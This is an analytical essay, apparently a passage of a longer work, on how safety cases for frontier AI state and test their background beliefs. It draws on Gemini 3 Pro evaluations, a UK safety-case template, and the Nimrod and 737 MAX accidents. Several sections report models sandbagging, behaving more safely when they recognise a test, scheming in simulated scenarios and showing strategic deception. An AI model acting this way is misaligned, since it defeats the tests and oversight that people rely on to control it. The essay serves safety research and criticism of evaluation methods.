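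A test's result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In its hacking tests, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. The right number of attempts depends on the safety claim. If a model will run thousands of times a day and one success could do serious harm, a 2% success rate is too high to support the claim that the model can't cause that harm.

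For the stealth and situational awareness exercises, Google DeepMind used 50 attempts and a scaffold that prompted the model to reason and reflect. This answers part of the reviewers' concern, but more attempts don't help if the model deliberately underperforms on all of them. Although Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at the older hacking challenges, it did not consistently do better on these exercises and often scored lower. Google took this as a sign that the model had not reached the level of concern. That may be right, but chance, unwillingness to do the exercises, or deliberate underperformance could also produce a low score. When a stronger model does worse than a weaker one, testers should check the test before treating the score as reassuring.

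### Tests that the model recognises

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a particular problem for DeepMind's argument that the model would be safe even if it were misaligned. To support that claim, the tests have to work on a misaligned model, which might have a reason to score low. The reviewers object that the safety case assumes the inability it is meant to demonstrate, since a model with even modest strategic awareness could spoil the tests.

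A model can underperform selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated system that places Gemini models in simulated settings and looks for sabotage. The models misbehaved in around 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the test software actively tried to provoke them. The Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more reasoning related to scheming than the Gemini 2.5 models. Some models correctly recognised that a scenario was a test, which typically made them act more safely but sometimes less safely.

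If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate understates how often it would misbehave when it believed the setting was real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of all tests, but never in the 40% that it recognises. Its rate in the other 60% is then 5%. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its rate in the rest is 15%. Testers should therefore report how often the model recognised a test as well as how often it misbehaved, because readers need both figures to estimate its rate in settings it believes are real.

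Evaluation awareness affects tests of capability differently. A model that recognises a test of its hacking skill and still tries its best gives an accurate result. Recognition makes the result misleading only if the model also chooses to fail. Safer behaviour in recognised tests shows that recognition can change what models do, although it doesn't show that they deliberately fail capability tests. A developer can therefore no longer take the third belief for granted.

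### Asking a model what it would do

Some tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model which of several actions it would take, without having it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call these questionnaire-style assessments, and argue that inferring a model's behaviour from them requires two strong background beliefs. The first is that the model's answers indicate how it would behave as an agent, with a scaffold that lets it use tools. The second is that its behaviour in some real situations indicates how it would behave in others.

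They focus on the first belief and compare the two cases. A questionnaire gives the morally important facts, while an agent must pick them out from a stream of messages and files. A questionnaire also usually offers a few ready-made actions, whereas an agent builds its own from many small steps. Each step may look harmless, and which one mattered may become clear only afterwards. The agent also keeps a record of its actions, so its earlier mistakes can affect its later ones.

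Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments that support the same conclusion, though they call this evidence preliminary and the question still open. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, so at least some of those answers must be wrong as predictions of the model's behavior. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests when they act as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent.

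DeepMind's exercises avoid the worst of this problem because they test what a model can do and don't depend on its ability to predict its own behaviour. However, the model attempted them with a particular scaffold, and later users may build others. Any test differs from the system that people will actually use, and the difference between a questionnaire and an agent is an extreme case. The fourth belief in the table has to cover that case and smaller differences, such as a new scaffold.

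### The British template

Before DeepMind published its template for inability arguments, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had written their own, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, break this down into particular kinds of attack, choose tasks that stand in for the skills involved, and test the model on those tasks.

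The template has side-claims at many of the points where the reviewers found a gap in DeepMind's argument. One is that the tasks are good indicators of skill in realistic conditions, and another is that the pass marks correspond to real differences in usefulness to an attacker. The developer supports these two with expert opinion and with experiments on how well people do without the model. A further side-claim is that the testers did not underestimate the model, either because they made too little effort or because the model was sandbagging. To show sufficient effort, the testers should keep improving their prompts and scaffolds until further work brings little gain, and let outsiders review the records.

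To address sandbagging, Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model further on examples of the task done well. A model that had been hiding its ability would probably then show it, unless it had suddenly become much more capable, and developers can check for sudden jumps by comparing the results of successive models. The method can fail, for instance if the examples are poorly suited to the model. But it would partly answer the charge that DeepMind's argument is circular, because evidence from further training and from weaker models doesn't depend on the tested model trying its best.

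Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. They also considered sandbagging less important for their claim, which is about people misusing a model. Someone making DeepMind's claim about a misaligned model today would need new evidence to rely on either reason.

The template has weaknesses. It recommends testing at least the easiest kinds of attack, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. But a model may fail at something easy and succeed at something hard, unlike people, who usually learn easy things first. The template also makes some assumptions without supporting them, including that nothing else could be wrong with the tasks if they and their pass marks are adequate, and that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for underestimating a model.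 Rushby would ask for evidence for both, since each is a claim that nothing has been missed. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases about advanced AI.

A template is also easier to complete than a safety case. DeepMind had to argue from its actual tests and results, while Goemans and colleagues could describe good evidence without having to find it.

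### What Google did with the argument

Google kept using the argument for later models. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational awareness exercises and one of four stealth exercises. (The report gives the number of stealth exercises as five in one place and four elsewhere.) Google concluded that the model had not reached the lower of its two levels for misalignment, but it set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, because this kind of testing was so new. It had tested a similar, earlier version of the model, so its conclusion also depended on the background belief that the final version was not materially different. Google stated this belief and relied on general capability tests to support it.

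The report nevertheless relied on the inability argument to answer a finding by outside testers, who had observed that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Any doubt about the exercises should therefore have extended to this reply.

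Google published the model card for its successor, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), in February. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported better results on the misalignment tests but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the level of concern, and gave no details. Without those details, nobody outside Google can judge whether "inconsistent" means one success in three or one in a hundred, or whether harm would require consistency.

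The next version of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared in April. It replaces the exploratory levels with a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. The definition refers to getting round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds like a lower bar than top human-level stealth and partly meets the reviewers' first objection. The wording was probably not a response to the review, since Google had used the same phrase in November and the review is dated ten days after the new policy.

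Once a model reaches the level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. The assessment may consider the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would make it dangerous. To support that judgement, Google will need tests of how the model behaves, and will have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

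If a model reaches none of the levels in the policy, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, on the grounds that the model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. In 2025 the inability argument came with no criteria for accepting risk, but now it is part of such a criterion. Google also says it will try to test models with appropriate scaffolds and other additions, which bears on the third and fourth beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong about a particular model, however, it will still be classified as below the level, and the assessments meant for dangerous models will not begin.

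## Whether stating the beliefs improves judgement

DeepMind had acknowledged half of the doubts that its outside reviewers listed, but its argument still depended on beliefs with little support, so writing a doubt down evidently doesn't settle it. There are good reasons to expect that stating background beliefs will improve judgement, but that claim needs evidence too.

### What a written belief allows people to do

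Once an engineer writes a belief down, other people can check it. The engineer at Mill Road may not know how often storms interrupt the power there, but someone at the electricity company can look it up if she asks.

Stating a belief also lets people monitor whether it stays true. If the pump argument depends on steady power, the water company can decide to reopen it whenever the site loses power more than twice in a year. Nobody would set such a limit for an unstated belief, so the argument would look just as good after the supply deteriorated.

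Stated beliefs also help reviewers find out why they disagree. Two reviewers of the earlier test for a dangerous capability might draw very different conclusions from the same pass because one trusts the test more than the other. If they compare their beliefs about the test, they can agree to check it instead of arguing about how dangerous AI is in general, as they might if they compared only their conclusions.

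In each case the benefit comes from what somebody does next.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

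The Nimrod had a recent safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The report's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Preparing the safety case therefore became a matter of ticking boxes.

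A long record is some evidence of safety, but less than people tend to think. Suppose a fleet has one catastrophic fire every ten years on average. It has a 5% chance of going 30 years without one, so a clean record of that length doesn't show that such fires are very rare. The record is also evidence about the future only if the aircraft and its use stay the same. In 1982, engineers added equipment to the Nimrod for refuelling in the air, and Nimrod XV230 caught fire shortly after being refuelled that way.

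If the safety case had included "The Nimrod is safe because it has flown for 30 years" as a premise, a reviewer could have raised both points. Instead, people treated the belief as a reason not to look hard for hazards, so nobody had to defend it. Writing it down might not have helped, though, because people seldom challenge a statement they all accept.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did state the belief that turned out to be wrong. Its 737 MAX had software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

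*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines Boeing's reasoning about what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it, and follow a memorised procedure, all without exceptional skill. It made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

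Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are, so by trusting the pilots' response, Boeing also reduced the evidence it needed about the rest of the system.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column become heavier, and notice the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. On the real flights, the same false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

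The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the switches that would have stopped it. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that someone later turned the system back on. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

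The simulator tests depended on a further belief, that pilots would respond to a moving stabiliser in the same way whatever had caused it to move. Stating a belief and testing it are separate steps, and the test depends on other beliefs. The regulator's approval may have made this harder to see, since an assumption that official guidance permits can look like one that has already been checked. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error when operating a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and use them to re-examine the ones its own guidance allowed.

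We can't learn from two accidents how often stating a belief helps. If an engineer states a belief, finds that it is false and changes the design, there is no crash to investigate. Judging from accidents alone would repeat the mistake of the *Challenger* managers who looked only at the flights with damage.

### Experiments on considering the opposite

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each group thought the study supporting its own view was better, and after reading the same evidence, the two groups' reported views were further apart than before.

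Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two remedies in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to reduce their bias. Other students showed much less bias after being told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Like the boiler engineer's exercise of supposing that the boiler burst anyway, the second instruction gives people a specific question to answer instead of asking them to be fair.

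This experiment used invented studies, so it could show only that people treated the evidence more evenly, not that they came closer to the truth. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used general-knowledge questions, which have correct answers. People chose between two answers and said how confident they were, and they tended to be overconfident. Their confidence became more realistic when they wrote down a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote down a reason for it. This suggests that an engineer will gain more from asking how a background belief could be false than from listing the beliefs that support her claim.

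Asking for too many reasons can have the opposite effect. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people read about a nineteenth-century war and list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten thought the actual outcome had been more predictable than those asked for two did, apparently because they found it hard to think of ten. Similarly, an engineer who struggles to fill in a form with spaces for ten doubts may conclude that her system must be safe.

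### Trials with intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies train their staff in structured techniques for avoiding bias, so they provide evidence about how such techniques affect professionals' judgement. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses and marks in a table which evidence is inconsistent with each. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, then checks whether her conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that may be wrong or misleading. This last step is the closest to stating background beliefs.

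The results are discouraging. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues asked 24 people to judge what caused an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem whose correct probabilities were known. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. A 2018 paper by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, which appears to report the same experiment, found that the analysts without ACH were slightly more accurate. A statistical correction worked much better than ACH. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities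 to add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

These trials were small and could easily have missed a modest improvement. With 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Engineers state beliefs mainly so that they can check the doubtful ones, but the analysts in these trials had to work from the information they were given. The trials therefore show that a sensible technique can fail to help the professionals who use it, but not that stating beliefs is useless.

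### How little anyone has measured on safety cases

There is very little comparable evidence about safety cases. Greenwell and colleagues counted fallacies in three of them but did not compare different ways of writing them. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested their cards with engineers. Hawkins uses a simplified insulin pump to illustrate his method for writing better safety cases. The example shows how to follow the method, but not whether it leads to better decisions.

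A suitable trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a safety case with a known serious fault, prepare versions with and without the background beliefs stated, and give each version to randomly chosen reviewers. They would count how many reviewers found the fault and how many raised false alarms. If 40% found it without the stated beliefs and 60% found it with them, researchers would need nearly 100 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could spare 200 qualified people, which may explain why nobody seems to have run such a trial.

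*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study of ten AI safety papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim.

Navaie scored only ten papers, so the true share that cite an independent check could be as high as 28%, and he scored them alone. He also scored eight influential papers against a stricter standard, which calls for a structured register of assumptions, known gaps and possible failures. None of the eight included such a register. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but three of the four groups have partial marks in his table.

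### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins credits her with the complaints about late writing and paperwork that he also makes. Her most relevant objection here is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because their authors begin with the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. If she is right, asking authors to state their background beliefs could make matters worse, because they will write down whichever beliefs support that conclusion.

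Hawkins designed his method to prevent this. The engineer treats "The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use" as a proposal to investigate. She breaks it down into a few smaller claims, then looks for challenges to them and deals with those before going into more detail. An independent reviewer examines the result. The experiments give this reply some support, since a specific question at each step helped the students more than a general instruction to be fair. But the engineer is assessing her own system, and she may have more reason than a student to want a particular answer.

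Haddon-Cave proposed calling safety cases "risk cases" to remind people to look for danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Renaming safety cases would probably have achieved little alone, because it is close to telling people to be unbiased.

Feakins and colleagues direct a criticism like Leveson's at AI developers. They argue that most work on safety cases for advanced AI treats them as something to write when a model is ready for release. Under that approach, the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, treat a test flight without a crash as only part of their evidence. They also rely on the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and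 colleagues want AI developers to start identifying hazards before training, record what they did about each one, and keep doing both until they retire the model.

This would also give developers better support for some background beliefs. Suppose a developer removed information about biological weapons from a model's training data. The removal is a reason to expect the model to lack the relevant knowledge, whether or not the model tries its best in a test. This inference needs its own background beliefs, such as that the filter worked and that the model can't piece the knowledge together from other sources, but the model can't make those beliefs false by deliberately underperforming.

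According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases for AI in general have bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. This shows that developers can write safety cases and still concentrate on evidence, but it doesn't show that developers under pressure to release a model will write proper ones. Showing that would take evidence about how developers behave, and Feakins and colleagues offer only a worked example.

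### Long lists and trivial doubts

A safety case that states every belief can make the important one hard to find, as happened on the Ariane project. Hawkins similarly criticises authors who include information "just in case". He separates the safety argument from the confidence argument, and includes in the safety argument only claims with a direct role in causing or preventing the hazard.

By this rule, Boeing's belief about pilots would belong in the safety argument, because the pilots' response was supposed to prevent the crash. The belief about the Nimrod's 30 years of service would go in the confidence argument. The rule shortens the safety argument, but both beliefs mattered, so a reviewer can't use it to decide what to check first. It seems better to list beliefs by how much the conclusion would change if each were false, and to have someone other than the author choose the order.

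An author can also add trivial doubts to make the argument look thorough, which is part of what Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking. Suppose she lists ten doubts and resolves nine, leaving a serious one unresolved. She can report that she has resolved 90%. If she then adds 40 trivial doubts and resolves them all, the figure rises to 98%, although the serious doubt remains.

One reply is to ignore the count, as engineers using Assurance 2.0 do when they let a single unanswered doubt block the main claim. But the author can still call the serious doubt residual, so a reviewer has to ask why the risk is tolerable. Padding also takes up the reviewer's time, and no rule about the main claim prevents that.

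### Reasons to hide a weak point

Asking people to state their weakest beliefs works only if they are willing to. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, the company that prepared much of the Nimrod safety case, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included the fire hazard from the hot pipes, which probably destroyed XV230. He also found that the company had deliberately not told its customer how much of this work was unfinished.

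AI developers have a similar incentive. Navaie points out that a company that pays for hostile checks of its own safety claims, and publishes its doubts, may lose funding, staff or time that its competitors keep. He therefore doesn't expect companies to adopt his proposed rules voluntarily. He suggests that conferences require a register of assumptions before accepting major safety claims, that regulators and buyers ask for the same, and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important results.

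Navaie acknowledges that these measures could lead people to fill in registers without thinking. His safeguards include random inspections and a lottery to decide which claims an outside team will try to reproduce. If the lottery selected one claim in ten, a company with five hollow claims would have a 41% chance of having at least one examined. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation, although an outside team can miss a fault. Navaie describes the whole scheme as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

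A reviewer can also discourage honesty if she rejects arguments that list serious doubts and approves those that list none, because authors will learn to leave their doubts out. She can avoid this by searching for doubts herself before reading the author's list, as DeepMind's reviewers did in their first reading. An author who omitted an obvious doubt would then look worse than one who admitted it.

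### Whether the decision-maker understands the argument

Even an honest and complete list of beliefs is little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a safety case once showed that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. This no longer follows when people are rushed and AI can write a document that looks coherent.

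They propose that the decision-maker write a short statement of what she understands about the system, the safety argument, the decision, and why she is facing this decision instead of some alternative. She should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. One suggested test is to give her a plausible but flawed argument written by a machine and see whether she finds the flaw.

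She also lists what she doesn't understand and records whether her decision depends on it. For instance, she may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters and she has good reason to trust the people who ran it. If the decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. This helps shorten a long list of beliefs by directing her attention to those that could change her decision.

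Barrett and colleagues also warn of "pathological coherence", in which an argument fits together only because its authors have left out awkward facts. They suggest asking whether those authors have played down disagreements between experts, or made the argument work by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Boeing's simulator tests might have prompted the second question, because they included the moving stabiliser but excluded the faulty sensor and its alerts.

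Four people, supported by two others, tried the method for 12 weeks. They played the staff of an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a Gemini model to write software. They began with a plan to use the model throughout the company, found serious problems with using DeepMind's argument for their purpose, and narrowed the plan to a coding tool with additional safeguards. They then changed the decision from whether to deploy the tool to whether to invest in developing the safeguards and gathering evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit that they still didn't understand parts of an argument they had worked on themselves.

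Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method can be applied and that it improved the plan. But no second team worked without the method, and careful people with 12 weeks might have reached the same conclusion anyway. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also leave open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technical director who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.
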